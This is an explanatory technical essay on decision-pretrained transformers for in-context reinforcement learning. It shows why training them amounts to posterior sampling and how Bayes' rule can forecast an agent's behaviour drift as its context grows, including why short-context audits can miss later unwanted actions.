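# Decision-pretrained transformers as posterior samplers: forecasting how behaviour drifts as evidence accumulates

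## Decision-pretrained transformers, task beliefs and behaviour drift

A decision-pretrained transformer (DPT) is a neural network that takes in a record of interactions with an environment and outputs, for each available action, the probability that it is the best one. *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and proved that, under idealised conditions, the trained network acts like an agent that keeps a Bayesian belief about which environment it is in, draws one environment at random from that belief, and does what would be best there. If this description holds, one can use Bayes' rule to calculate in advance how the agent's behaviour will change as its record of interactions grows.

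### Bandits, Markov decision processes and contexts

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward by trial and error, and its simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit. An agent has several actions to choose from, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each arm pays a random reward around a mean that the agent does not know, and the agent pulls one arm per round. If it always pulls the arm that has paid best so far, it may never discover that a neglected arm is better. If it keeps trying everything, it wastes rounds on bad arms. Researchers score the compromise by cumulative regret, the sum over rounds of the gap between the best arm's mean and the mean of the arm the agent pulled:

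$$\text{Regret} = \sum_k \left(\mu_{a^\star} - \mu_{a_k}\right)$$

An agent that has settled on the best arm adds nothing more to this sum.

A Markov decision process adds states. At each step the agent observes the current state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total reward. A bandit is the special case with a single state and one-step episodes. One environment of either kind, with its own rewards and dynamics, is a *task*. The agent isn't told which task it faces, so it has to infer this from the states and rewards it observes after acting.

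A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, reads a sequence and computes an output at each position by combining information from other positions. In the causal version, which DPT uses, each output depends only on that position and earlier ones. The sequence is called the network's context, which is text for a language model and the record of states, actions and rewards for a DPT. Reading a context does not change the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training.

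In-context reinforcement learning means improving at a new task by conditioning on past interactions with it, while the weights stay fixed. Conventional reinforcement-learning algorithms update weights as they learn and typically start from scratch on every task. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) credits the term to Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, and says that most work on the topic uses small models trained from scratch on games or robotics. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the rise in performance as information about the task accumulates "in-context improvement", and excludes methods that do not show it.

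### Training a DPT

Lee and colleagues turn reinforcement learning into a prediction problem with labelled examples. The trainer builds each example as follows.

1. Sample a task $\tau$ from the pretraining distribution $\mathcal{T}_{\text{pre}}$. In the basic bandit experiments this meant drawing the means of five arms, each uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Collect a context $D$ of $n$ interactions with that task. A random policy can produce it, or an expert, or another learning algorithm. For the bandits, the trainer drew the frequency of each arm at random for every context, so that some contexts spread their pulls widely and others stuck mostly to one arm.
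3. Sample a query state $s_{\text{query}}$, the state in which the network must pick an action. A bandit has only one state, so here the step is empty.
4. Label the query state with the optimal action $a^\star$ for the task. The trainer knows the task, even though the network does not, and for a bandit simply reads off the arm with the highest mean.

The network $M_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, then learns to predict the label from the query state and the context. Training minimises the cross-entropy at every context length:

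$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \sum_{j=1}^{n} -\log M_\theta\!\left(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\right)$$

Here $D_j$ is the first $j$ interactions of the context, and the expectation runs over tasks, contexts, query states and labels. Each term is small when the network puts high probability on the optimal action and grows without limit as that probability goes to zero. Because the transformer is causal, a single pass over the context yields a prediction for every $j$. The label is the same for every $j$, so the network has to learn how confident to be after a given number of interactions. With no interactions, its output amounts to a prior over which action is best.

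This objective has no explicit term for exploration or total reward. It requires optimal actions for every training task, which are unavailable in many domains. Lee and colleagues replaced them with actions from agents trained separately on each task with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and lost little performance. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant that doesn't need optimal actions. It imitates the actions in ordinary logged data but gives more weight to those that a second network estimates to be better than the logged policy's average.

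### Offline and online use

The finished model can run on a new task in two ways. Offline, it receives a fixed record of someone else's interactions and takes the most probable action in each state. Online, it starts with an empty context and *samples* each action from its predicted probabilities. Each episode of its own experience is then added to the context, and its next predictions condition on the longer record.

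In online use, sampling makes the agent explore at first, because its early predictions are spread over many actions. As the context fills, the probabilities concentrate and the exploration stops. Lee and colleagues point out that online use also creates a mismatch, because other policies generated the contexts the network saw in training, whereas online it reads contexts it produced itself. Every transformer of this type also has a limited context window. *Vintix II* (Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that reads 4,096 positions, and drops the oldest interaction once the window is full.

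Algorithm distillation, the earlier method of Laskin and colleagues, trains a transformer to imitate a learning process. They ran a conventional reinforcement-learning algorithm on many separate tasks, saved the complete learning history from each, and trained the network to predict the next action in the history. Since the recorded learner keeps getting better, the network can predict well only by reproducing the improvement. The context therefore has to be long enough to contain some improvement. In their tests, signs of in-context learning appeared once the context was about one episode long, and a near-optimal learner needed two to four episodes. A distilled model, trained on full learning histories, thus predicts what a learner at that stage would do next, while a DPT, trained on optimal action labels, predicts what someone who knew the task would do.

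### Task beliefs and Thompson sampling

Bayes' rule says how an agent with a prior over tasks should revise it after reading a context:

$$P(\tau \mid D) = \frac{\mathcal{T}_{\text{pre}}(\tau)\, P(D \mid \tau)}{\sum_{\tau'} \mathcal{T}_{\text{pre}}(\tau')\, P(D \mid \tau')}$$

The prior $\mathcal{T}_{\text{pre}}(\tau)$ is how common the task was in pretraining, and $P(D \mid \tau)$ is how probable the observed record would be if $\tau$ were the true task. The denominator makes the results add up to one. With a continuum of tasks, the sum becomes an integral. The result is called the task posterior, or task belief.

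Suppose a bandit has two arms and only two possible tasks, which are equally common. In task L the left arm pays out 80% of the time and the right arm 20%, and in task R these rates are swapped. Before any pull, the belief in L is 50%. One payout from the left arm raises it to 80%, and a second raises it to about 94%. If the third pull of the left arm pays nothing, the belief falls back to 80%.

Thompson sampling, which William R. Thompson proposed in 1933, turns such a belief into behaviour. Each round, the agent draws one hypothesis from its posterior, pulls the arm that would be best if that hypothesis were true, and updates the posterior on the reward. In the example, it would pull the left arm half the time at first, then 80%, then 94%. The agent explores because it is uncertain, so it needs no separate rule for when to experiment. Posterior sampling applies the same idea to Markov decision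 processes. The agent draws a whole task, follows that task's optimal policy for an episode, and updates the posterior. For most realistic families of tasks, nobody can compute the posterior exactly, so practitioners use approximations. A DPT never computes an explicit posterior, which is a large part of its appeal.

### The 2023 results

Lee and colleagues also used Thompson sampling as a baseline in the original bandit experiments. They trained the DPT on five-armed bandits with normally distributed rewards and contexts of up to 500 steps, and tested it on 200 new bandits. Offline, the DPT chose about as well as Thompson sampling and clearly better than a rule that picks the arm with the highest average so far. Online, its regret over 500 steps was similar to that of Thompson sampling and of UCB, an algorithm that gives rarely tried arms a bonus to force exploration. Similar regret does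 not establish that the algorithms behave the same way, and *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that trained DPTs fail statistical tests that an exact posterior sampler should pass.

The other main result comes from Dark Room, a 10 × 10 grid with one hidden goal square. The agent knows its own position and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal, over episodes of 100 steps. Lee and colleagues used 80 of the squares as goals in training and held out the other 20. On the held-out goals, they gave the model contexts from a random walk that had collected an average reward of 1.1, and the model then collected 61.5. An algorithm-distillation model did worse from the same contexts. A score of 61.5 is still well short of perfect, since an agent that knew the goal would collect about 83 even if the goal were in the far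 corner. Presumably some of the random walks never reached the goal, so the model could only rule out the squares they had visited.

These networks were very small, with four layers and 32-dimensional embeddings. Polubarov and colleagues have since trained a DPT-style model with 928 million parameters on 209 tasks in ten domains, including robotic manipulation, building climate control and driving. When they ran it online on its training tasks, its scores rose over successive episodes in most domains. In four domains it nearly matched the demonstrators from the first episode, which left little room for improvement in context.

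### Behaviour drift

Behaviour drift is a change in an agent's action probabilities as its context grows, with its weights fixed. An agent that pulls the left arm on one round and the right arm on the next has not drifted if it gave each arm a 50% probability both times. Drift is measured by comparing short and long contexts at the same query state, so a different action in a different state does not count.

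Much of this drift is wanted. The Thompson sampler that raises its probability of choosing the better arm from 50% to 94% is behaving as its designers hoped, and in-context improvement is drift that raises reward. Drift is unwanted when it moves the agent towards actions its operator would not have approved, or away from ones the operator relied on. The agent updates its belief the same way in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing the operator's purpose.

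The distinction matters to an auditor, meaning anyone who has to judge from tests how an agent will behave in use. Short contexts are easy to test, and the long contexts that the agent will write for itself do not exist before deployment. But with a short context, the agent acts close to its prior. In the two-armed bandit, suppose that task R made up one in a thousand of the training tasks, and that the operator does not want anyone to pull the right arm, whatever the reward. With an empty context, a posterior sampler pulls it 0.1% of the time. Each unrewarded pull of the left arm, or rewarded pull of the right, multiplies the odds of task R by four. After two such observations the agent pulls the right arm 1.6% of the time, after five about 51%, and after ten 99.9%.

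An auditor who stopped at two observations would probably record no right-arm pulls in a couple of dozen trials. That count would be accurate but nearly useless for predicting behaviour in the tenth round. To forecast that round better, the auditor needs to estimate how common task R is under the agent's prior and how strongly each new observation favours it.

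## Why predicting optimal actions amounts to posterior sampling

A network minimises cross-entropy only if it gives each label the probability with which that label occurs. The posterior and the sampling step in a DPT both follow from this general property, although neither appears in the training objective.

### From cross-entropy to a posterior sampler

Consider all the training examples that share one query state $s$ and one context $D$. Several tasks could have produced that context, so the labels on these examples disagree. Let $P(a^\star \mid s, D)$ be the proportion of them with the label $a^\star$. The network has the same input each time and therefore gives the same output, and its average loss is

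$$-\sum_{a} P(a \mid s, D)\,\log M_\theta(a \mid s, D) \;=\; \mathrm{H}(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M_\theta)$$

The entropy $\mathrm{H}(P)$ measures how much the labels vary and doesn't depend on the network's weights. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the network's output is from the label proportions $P$. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so the best possible network outputs $P$.

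In the two-armed bandit with tasks L and R, some training examples have a context that consists of one payout from the left arm. Of these examples, 80% come from task L and have the label "left". A network that gives "left" a probability of 80% has an average loss of 0.50 across all the examples with this context, compared with 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.93 at 99%. Training therefore penalises overconfidence in "left" as well as underconfidence, even though "left" is the better guess.

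The remaining step is to sort the examples by the task they came from. A proportion $P(\tau \mid D)$ of them come from task $\tau$, and within that task the labels follow the optimal policy $\pi^\star_\tau$. Adding up over tasks gives

$$P(a^\star \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\; \pi^\star_\tau(a^\star \mid s)$$

The equivalence between predicting optimal actions and posterior sampling relies on two details of how the trainer builds the examples. The trainer draws the query state independently of the task, so the query state gives no evidence about which task was drawn. The label depends only on the task and the query state, so once those are fixed, the context makes no difference to it.

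A posterior sampler draws task $\tau$ with probability $P(\tau \mid D)$ and plays $\pi^\star_\tau$. Its probability of playing $a^\star$ in state $s$ is the same sum. Sampling one action from the network's output is therefore equivalent to drawing a task and playing its best action, although the network never has to represent a task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls this behaviour probability matching because the agent plays each action with the probability that it is optimal. Chen and colleagues also define a posterior sampler by its behaviour, requiring that some prior over tasks and some fixed rule from tasks to actions together reproduce the network's action probabilities.

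The equivalence holds only when the DPT samples its actions. When used offline, a DPT takes the most probable action, so after one payout it pulls the left arm every time, whereas a posterior sampler would pull it 80% of the time.

The context doesn't have to contain rewards either. The derivation holds for any record whose probability depends on the task. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) trains a DPT variant on contexts that contain only comparisons, each marking which of two actions or trajectories is preferable. The labels are still optimal actions, and the model still adapts to new tasks.

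### Theorem 1 and its assumptions

For a bandit, the argument so far is nearly the whole result. An episode of a Markov decision process has many steps, and a posterior sampler acts on the same sampled task throughout, so matching its action probabilities one state at a time isn't enough. Theorem 1 of Lee and colleagues concerns whole episodes. Let $\tau_c$ be the task the agent is really in and $D$ the context from earlier episodes. Write $\xi_H$ for the sequence of states and actions in an episode of $H$ steps. Run a posterior sampler with prior $\mathcal{T}_{\text{pre}}$ for one episode, and run the DPT for one episode, sampling its actions. Then for every possible sequence,

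$$\Pr\left[\text{DPT produces } \xi_H\right] \;=\; \Pr\left[\text{posterior sampler produces } \xi_H\right]$$

The real task $\tau_c$ is arbitrary. The theorem guarantees that the DPT will act as a posterior sampler with the pretraining prior would, but not that it will do well in that task.

The strongest assumption is an exact fit. For every input, the network's output must equal the corresponding conditional probability under the pretraining distribution. Lee and colleagues justify this with a standard result on maximum likelihood. Suppose that training picks the best-fitting network from a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ that contains the correct one, using $N$ independent examples. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

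$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\| M_\theta - P_{\text{pre}} \big\|_1^2 \;\le\; \frac{8 \log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}{N}$$

The error shrinks as the data grow, but it is an average over the inputs that pretraining produces. The network could be badly wrong on a type of context that appears once in a million examples, and the average would barely change. The result also assumes that training finds the best network in the class, which gradient descent does not guarantee.

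The theorem also requires sufficient support, meaning that any context, query state or history the agent might encounter must have had some chance of appearing in pretraining. Otherwise, the conditional probability that the network is supposed to match is undefined.

The contexts must be *compliant*, meaning that each action depends only on the current state and the interactions so far, and not on hidden knowledge of the task. Formally, $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}(a_i \mid s_i, D_{i-1}; \tau)$ is the same for every $\tau$. A random policy satisfies this, and so does a learning algorithm that starts with no knowledge of the task and chooses each action from its own past interactions, but an expert who knows the task does not.

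To see why compliance matters, write out the probability of a context under a task:

$$P(D \mid \tau) = \prod_{j} \underbrace{\mathcal{D}_{\text{pre}}(a_j \mid s_j, D_{j-1}; \tau)}_{\text{choice of action}} \; \underbrace{R_\tau(r_j \mid s_j, a_j)\; T_\tau(s'_j \mid s_j, a_j)}_{\text{reward and next state}}$$

If an action has the same probability of being chosen under every task, that probability cancels in Bayes' rule, and only the rewards and transitions count as evidence. In the two-armed bandit, suppose the collector pulls the left arm 90% of the time regardless of the task. The probability of a left payout then includes a factor of 0.9 under both L and R, so the belief in L after that payout is still 80%. If the collector knew the task and pulled the better arm 90% of the time, the choice of arm would also be evidence, and the same payout would raise the belief in L to 97%.

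This condition is easy to break by accident. In one variant of Dark Room, Lee and colleagues took the contexts from the saved experience of agents that had each trained on one task for 1,000 episodes. An agent's complete record is compliant, but a late episode shown on its own seems not to be, because the agent's actions reflect hundreds of earlier episodes that the context leaves out.

The last assumption changes the method. Lee and colleagues add a third input to the network, alongside the query state and the context. This input is a sequence $\xi$ of states, each paired with the action that the task's optimal policy takes there. The trainer can produce the sequence without interacting with the environment, by drawing states at random and labelling them with their optimal actions. When the agent is in use, the sequence instead holds the states it has visited and the actions it has taken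 in the current episode. In a bandit the sequence is always empty, so the modified method is the same as the original.

### How the proof works

The proof compares the two agents one step at a time. At the first step, neither agent has any history within the episode, and both start in a state set by the real task. Compliance ensures that the task posterior implicit in the pretraining data matches the one a posterior sampler would calculate, so both agents' action probabilities are the same sum over tasks.

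Now suppose that the two agents agree on the probability of every history up to step $h-1$. The real task determines the next state in the same way for both, so only the next action could differ. For the posterior sampler, it depends on which task the agent drew at the start of the episode. Someone who watches the agent can infer this from its actions:

$$P(\tau \text{ was drawn} \mid D, \xi_{h-1}) \;\propto\; P(\tau \mid D) \prod_{i=1}^{h-1} \pi^\star_\tau(a_i \mid s_i)$$

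When each task has a single best action in each state, every factor in the product is one or zero. Any task whose optimal policy would have acted differently has a factor of zero and is ruled out.

The DPT's pretraining distribution leads to the same expression. In training, the actions in $\xi$ came from the optimal policy for the same task as the label, so a network that fits the data learns to use them as evidence about the task, weighted by this product. The two agents therefore assign the same probabilities to the next action and, by induction, to the whole episode.

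In training, the actions in the sequence $\xi$ are optimal for the task, but in use they are the agent's own choices, which may be mistaken. The network still treats them as optimal. This is right for posterior sampling because it keeps the agent committed to whatever task its earlier actions imply. The agent takes in the episode's rewards only afterwards, when the episode is added to the context.

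### Redrawing at every step

The DPT in the original multi-step experiments lacks this extra input. Its output in each state is correct taken alone, but it cannot keep acting on the same task from one step to the next, so in effect it samples a task again at every step. Lee and colleagues call this version "a convenient approximation" to the one in the theorem.

The approximation can be poor, as a corridor example in *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) illustrates. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor, and the reward is equally likely to be at either end, $k$ steps away. The squares in between give no reward, and the agent knows this.

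A posterior sampler draws one of the two tasks, say "goal on the left", and walks left for $k$ steps. It always reaches an end, and it then knows where the reward is, whether or not it guessed right. An agent that redraws at each step goes left or right with equal probability every time, because nothing it sees on the way changes its belief. It reaches an end in $k$ steps only if all $k$ draws agree, which has probability

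$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k} = 2^{\,1-k}$$

For $k=5$ this is 1/16, and for $k=10$ it is 1/512. If $k=5$ and episodes last exactly five steps, the agent needs 16 episodes on average before it learns anything. The disadvantage is smaller with longer episodes. A random walk takes $k^2$ steps on average to reach one of the ends, which is 25 steps for $k=5$, compared with five for the posterior sampler.

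The added input $\xi$ fixes this. Once the agent has stepped left, only the task "goal on the left" is consistent with that step, so the network assigns "left" a probability of one from then on.

Dark Room has some of the same structure. Its labels move the agent up or down to the goal's row first, then along it. If the agent is in the sixth row of ten and every square is equally likely to be the goal, 40 goals call for a step up, 50 for a step down, and 10 for moving along the row or staying put. An agent that redraws at each step would spend most of its steps going up and down near the middle of the room, while a posterior sampler would walk straight to one square. Even so, the original DPT solved the held-out Dark Room tasks online faster on average than the algorithm-distillation model. The loss from redrawing was evidently tolerable in a small room, where wandering can also find the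 goal, but it would presumably be larger in a task that rewards only a long, consistent plan.

### The choice of context collector

A compliant collector's choices cancel out of the posterior, so it should not matter which compliant collector the trainer used. By Proposition 6.4 of Lee and colleagues, if two pretraining distributions differ only in how they generate contexts, and both methods are compliant and can produce the same set of contexts, then each optimal action has the same probability given the input under both. Networks that fit the two distributions exactly therefore make the same predictions, so contexts from a random policy and contexts from Thompson sampling would give the same DPT.

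A DPT can therefore outperform the algorithm that produced its contexts. Lee and colleagues tested this on linear bandits, where each arm has a fixed list of $d$ features and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them. The weights differ from task to task but are shared by all arms within a task, so pulling one arm gives information about the others. They used ten arms with two features each, and collected the contexts with a version of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. The trained DPT had clearly lower regret than this collector. Its regret was close to that of LinUCB, which, unlike the DPT, receives the features in advance. The collector did not exploit the linear structure, so the network must have learned it from the relation between the rewards and the optimal-action labels across tasks.

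### Regret bounds

Theorem 1 lets a DPT inherit whatever guarantees exist for posterior sampling. Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013), in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, proved a bound on the regret of posterior sampling, which Lee and colleagues carry over in Corollary 6.2. For tasks with $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the DPT's expected regret over $K$ episodes satisfies

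$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_{\text{test}}}\big[\text{Regret}\big] \;\le\; \tilde{O}\!\left(\mathcal{C}\, H^{3/2} S \sqrt{A K}\right)$$

$\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithmic factors. Since the bound grows with the square root of $K$, the regret per episode falls towards zero, and quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves the bound on it.

The constant $\mathcal{C}$ covers the mismatch between training and use. It is the largest factor by which any task is more common among the test tasks than in pretraining:

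$$\sup_\tau \frac{\mathcal{T}_{\text{test}}(\tau)}{\mathcal{T}_{\text{pre}}(\tau)} \le \mathcal{C}$$

If the two distributions are the same, $\mathcal{C}$ is 1. If a test task never occurred in pretraining, no finite $\mathcal{C}$ exists and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof replaces each task's test probability with $\mathcal{C}$ times its pretraining probability, which can be very pessimistic. In the auditor's example, where task R made up one in a thousand pretraining tasks, $\mathcal{C}$ is 1,000 if the agent now always faces R. But after about eight pulls on average, the agent assigns R and L equal probability. The mismatch therefore adds only a handful of bad rounds, although the bound allows regret to increase a thousandfold.

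Even with $\mathcal{C}=1$, the bound is too loose to be informative about the published experiments. Dark Room has 100 states, five actions and episodes of 100 steps, and Lee and colleagues ran about 40 episodes. Leaving out the hidden factors, the formula gives a regret of about 1.4 million. An agent that never found the goal would have a regret of less than 4,000, because it cannot lose more than one unit of reward per step. The bound would fall below the maximum possible regret only after roughly five million episodes. *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2016) gives a tighter bound for posterior sampling, with $\sqrt{S}$ in place of $S$, which would lower this threshold to about 50,000 episodes. So the bounds describe how regret grows in the long run and cannot explain why the DPT did well within 40 episodes.

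These bounds are also averages over tasks. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that posterior sampling can still learn slowly on individual hard tasks, and that later algorithms combine it with a bonus for unexplored actions to get worst-case guarantees.

For linear bandits with $d$ features, Corollary 6.3 bounds the DPT's regret over $K$ rounds by $\tilde{O}(d\sqrt{K})$ when the test tasks follow the pretraining distribution. The known bound for a Thompson sampler that ignores the features is $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{AK})$ with $A$ arms, which is much larger when there are many arms and few features. The difference is consistent with the experiment in which the DPT outperformed the algorithm that collected its context data.

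All these guarantees are for the version of DPT in Theorem 1. In multi-step tasks, they do not extend to the original version, which draws a new sample at each step.

### Finite data and imperfect networks

*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) drops the assumption of an exact fit and studies how far a network trained on $n$ trajectories can fall short of that fit. In its framework, a context algorithm collects the trajectories and an expert supplies a label at every step. The expert may have information that isn't in the network's input, such as the task, so the network can learn only the expert's average behaviour given the visible record. If the expert is the optimal policy, this average is the same sum over tasks as before, and the paper calls the result Thompson sampling. In a multi-step task, this is per-step Thompson sampling, because each step has its own label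 and the network doesn't condition on a task drawn earlier.

Their main theorem compares the total reward of the trained network over $T$ steps with that of the ideal averaged expert. With rewards no larger than 1 in size, the difference is, with high probability, at most

$$c\,T^2 \sqrt{\mathcal{R}}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal{N}\,T/\delta)}{n}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is a constant and $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure. The covering number $\mathcal{N}$ counts how many noticeably different behaviours the class of networks can produce, so it measures the model's capacity. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ measures how far the best network in the class is from the ideal. A bigger network can reduce $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$, but it raises $\mathcal{N}$ and needs more data.

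The factor $\mathcal{R}$ measures how much the averaged expert and the context algorithm diverge. It is the product of the ratios of their action probabilities over a whole trajectory, averaged over trajectories generated by the averaged expert. $\mathcal{R}$ is 1 if the two are the same algorithm, as in algorithm distillation. The factor accounts for the mismatch between the training contexts and those the agent generates in online use. The error bound doesn't need it for contexts of the kind the agent was trained on.

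This qualifies Proposition 6.4. With unlimited data, all compliant collectors with the same support give the same model. Lin and colleagues note that with limited data, a collector that behaves more like the eventual agent can reach that model with fewer samples. The penalty in the bound can be enormous. Suppose the contexts come from uniformly random pulls of five arms, while the averaged expert has settled on one arm. The ratio is then 5 in every round, and over ten such rounds $\mathcal{R}$ is almost ten million. DPTs trained on varied contexts do far better than the bound suggests, so I use it as a guide to which quantities matter, not as an estimate of the error.

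Lin and colleagues also construct a transformer that closely approximates Thompson sampling for linear bandits with normally distributed weights and noise. Its number of layers grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The construction doesn't show that training would find such a network, and their regret bound assumes that training reaches the best fit to the data.

A further result covers estimated labels. If nobody knows the optimal action, the trainer can estimate it from the complete trajectory, including the part the network has not yet seen. The guarantee still holds, with an extra error term, if the labels are distributed roughly as the posterior over optimal actions given that trajectory. Always using the most probable action as the label meets this condition only when the trajectory leaves almost no doubt about which action is optimal. The mismatch, measured as a divergence, is 0.06 when the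 most probable action has a posterior probability of 94%, and 0.69 when it has 50%.

### Continuous actions

A robot's motor commands are continuous, so a network cannot list a probability for each of them. Instead, it often outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, which has only one peak, while a posterior over optimal actions often has several. In the corridor, with $-1$ for left and $+1$ for right, the best-fitting normal distribution has its mean at 0. An agent sampling from it would often barely move, although standing still is optimal in neither task.

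Polubarov and colleagues use flow matching in Vintix II to avoid this. Each training step draws a random noise vector $x_0$ and a time $t$ between 0 and 1, and forms the point $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,a^\star$ on the straight line from the noise to the labelled action. The network takes $x_t$, $t$ and the transformer's summary of the context as input, and learns to predict the direction $a^\star - x_0$. To act, the agent draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps from $t=0$ to $t=1$. If the network has learned the average direction at every point exactly, the resulting actions have the same distribution as the labels, however many peaks it has. Each action is then a sample from $P(a^\star \mid s, D)$, as in the discrete case.

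Vintix II departs from the conditions of Theorem 1. It draws new noise for every action, so it redraws at each step. Its labels are the actions of trained demonstrators, which may not be optimal. Its contexts come from the same demonstrators with varying amounts of noise added, so they are not compliant. The fit is also unlikely to be exact, because the training data contain fewer interactions than the network has parameters. Polubarov and colleagues compare this ratio with the roughly 20 tokens per parameter recommended in studies of language models.

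The model nevertheless does well on many of the 46 tasks held out of training. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0% and the demonstrator 100%. With 2,500 interactions from a demonstrator as context, the model reached 102% in driving, 100% on a set of standard control problems, and 92% and 78% in two domains of building energy management. On unseen robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, its return was 63% higher than that of the group's earlier model, which used algorithm distillation. Because these results use expert contexts, they show that the model can infer a task from a demonstration but provide little evidence about whether it explores as a posterior sampler would.

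Polubarov and colleagues looked for posterior sampling more directly. They fixed a query state and drew 100 actions from the model with 0, 10, 100 and 500 interactions in the context. The spread of the actions shrank steadily as the context grew. A posterior sampler would show this pattern, but so would almost any learner that becomes more confident with more data, including one that becomes confident too fast.

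Starting from an empty context is the harder test because the model has to gather its own evidence. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well on the held-out tasks as it had with demonstrations. It did worse on Meta-World and two-handed manipulation, and Polubarov and colleagues conclude that such models are still limited in how they explore. Redrawing at every step would produce this kind of weakness. But Polubarov and colleagues also cite an earlier argument that the held-out Meta-World tasks cannot realistically be learned without extra information, and they report no experiment that separates the two explanations.

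## How a task posterior yields a forecast of later actions

A posterior sampler's action probabilities depend on its context only through its task belief. Forecasting that belief is therefore enough to forecast the agent's later actions, and Bayes' rule determines how each possible observation would change the belief. So a forecaster who knows the pretraining distribution can work out, without running the network, how an ideal DPT would behave.

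### The forecasting procedure

The calculation has four steps.

1. Write down the prior, which is how common each task was in pretraining.
2. Update the prior on the context so far. With two tasks A and B, the convenient quantity is the log-odds of B, meaning the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Each new pull of an arm $a$ with reward $r$ adds one term:

$$\ell_{n+1} = \ell_n + \log \frac{p_B(r \mid a)}{p_A(r \mid a)}, \qquad \ell_n = \log \frac{P(B \mid D_n)}{P(A \mid D_n)}$$

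3. Turn the log-odds back into a belief, $b_n = 1/(1+e^{-\ell_n})$, and the belief into action probabilities by weighting each task's optimal policy by the probability of that task.
4. Simulate forward. Draw an action from those probabilities, draw a reward from the task the agent is assumed to be in, update the log-odds, and repeat. Many simulated runs give the average action probability at each later round and its spread.

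The formula in step 2 has no term for the choice of arm, because in a compliant context that choice gives no evidence about the task. In a Markov decision process, each observation adds a second term, for the new state. Step 3 has to match the version of DPT being forecast. The forecaster draws one task per episode for the version in Theorem 1, as in the algorithm that Osband, Russo and Van Roy analysed in 2013, and one task per step for the original version.

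With a continuum of tasks, the same steps apply to a probability density. In the original five-armed bandits, the reward noise had a standard deviation of 0.3. After $N$ pulls of an arm, the belief about its mean is a normal distribution centred on the arm's average reward, with standard deviation $0.3/\sqrt{N}$, truncated to the interval from 0 to 1, the range of the uniform prior. The forecaster repeatedly draws a mean for each arm, and an arm's predicted action probability is the share of draws in which its mean is highest. William Thompson set out to calculate this probability for two treatments in 1933, in *On the likelihood that one unknown probability exceeds another*.

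Step 1 must use the prior from pretraining. The Thompson sampler that Lee and colleagues used as a baseline assumed normally distributed arm means, although those in the training tasks were drawn from a uniform distribution. It therefore only approximates the sampler that the theory predicts, particularly at short contexts, where the prior has the most influence.

Step 4 needs rewards, which the forecaster has to supply. As Chen and colleagues point out, a DPT predicts actions but not rewards, so it cannot generate its own future contexts. The source of the rewards determines what kind of forecast is possible.

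### How fast evidence accumulates

Suppose B is the true task and the agent pulls arm $a$. The average of the added term, over the rewards that B produces, is

$$\sum_r p_B(r \mid a) \log \frac{p_B(r \mid a)}{p_A(r \mid a)} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_B(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,p_A(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

The average gain in the log-odds of the true task from pulling an arm is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, now between the arm's reward distributions in the two tasks. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the log-odds never fall on average. If the agent chooses arm $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$, the average gain per round is the sum over arms of $\pi(a)$ times the divergence for arm $a$.

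*Example 1.* In task A, arm 1 pays out 70% of the time and arm 2 pays out 30% of the time. In task B the rates are reversed. B made up 10% of the training tasks, and the agent is in B. Arm 2 is the best arm only in B, so the agent's probability of pulling arm 2 equals its belief that it is in B.

The log-odds of B start at $\log(0.1/0.9) = -2.20$. A payout from arm 2 or a failure of arm 1 adds $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, and the opposite results subtract the same amount. Whichever arm the agent pulls, the result favours B 70% of the time. The log-odds therefore rise by an average of $0.7 \times 0.847 - 0.3 \times 0.847 = 0.339$ per pull, and their average reaches zero (even odds) after $2.20/0.339 \approx 6.5$ pulls.

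Individual runs vary widely around this average. After seven pulls, the agent favours B in 65% of runs, but in 13% its belief in B has moved away from the truth, to below 5%. Later, the average log-odds become a poor guide to behaviour. After 20 pulls they correspond to a belief of 99%, but the average belief over runs is only 88%. In runs where the agent is already nearly certain of B, more evidence raises the log-odds but barely changes behaviour, while in a few unlucky runs the agent still pulls mostly the wrong arm. This is why step 4 simulates whole runs instead of just extending the average.

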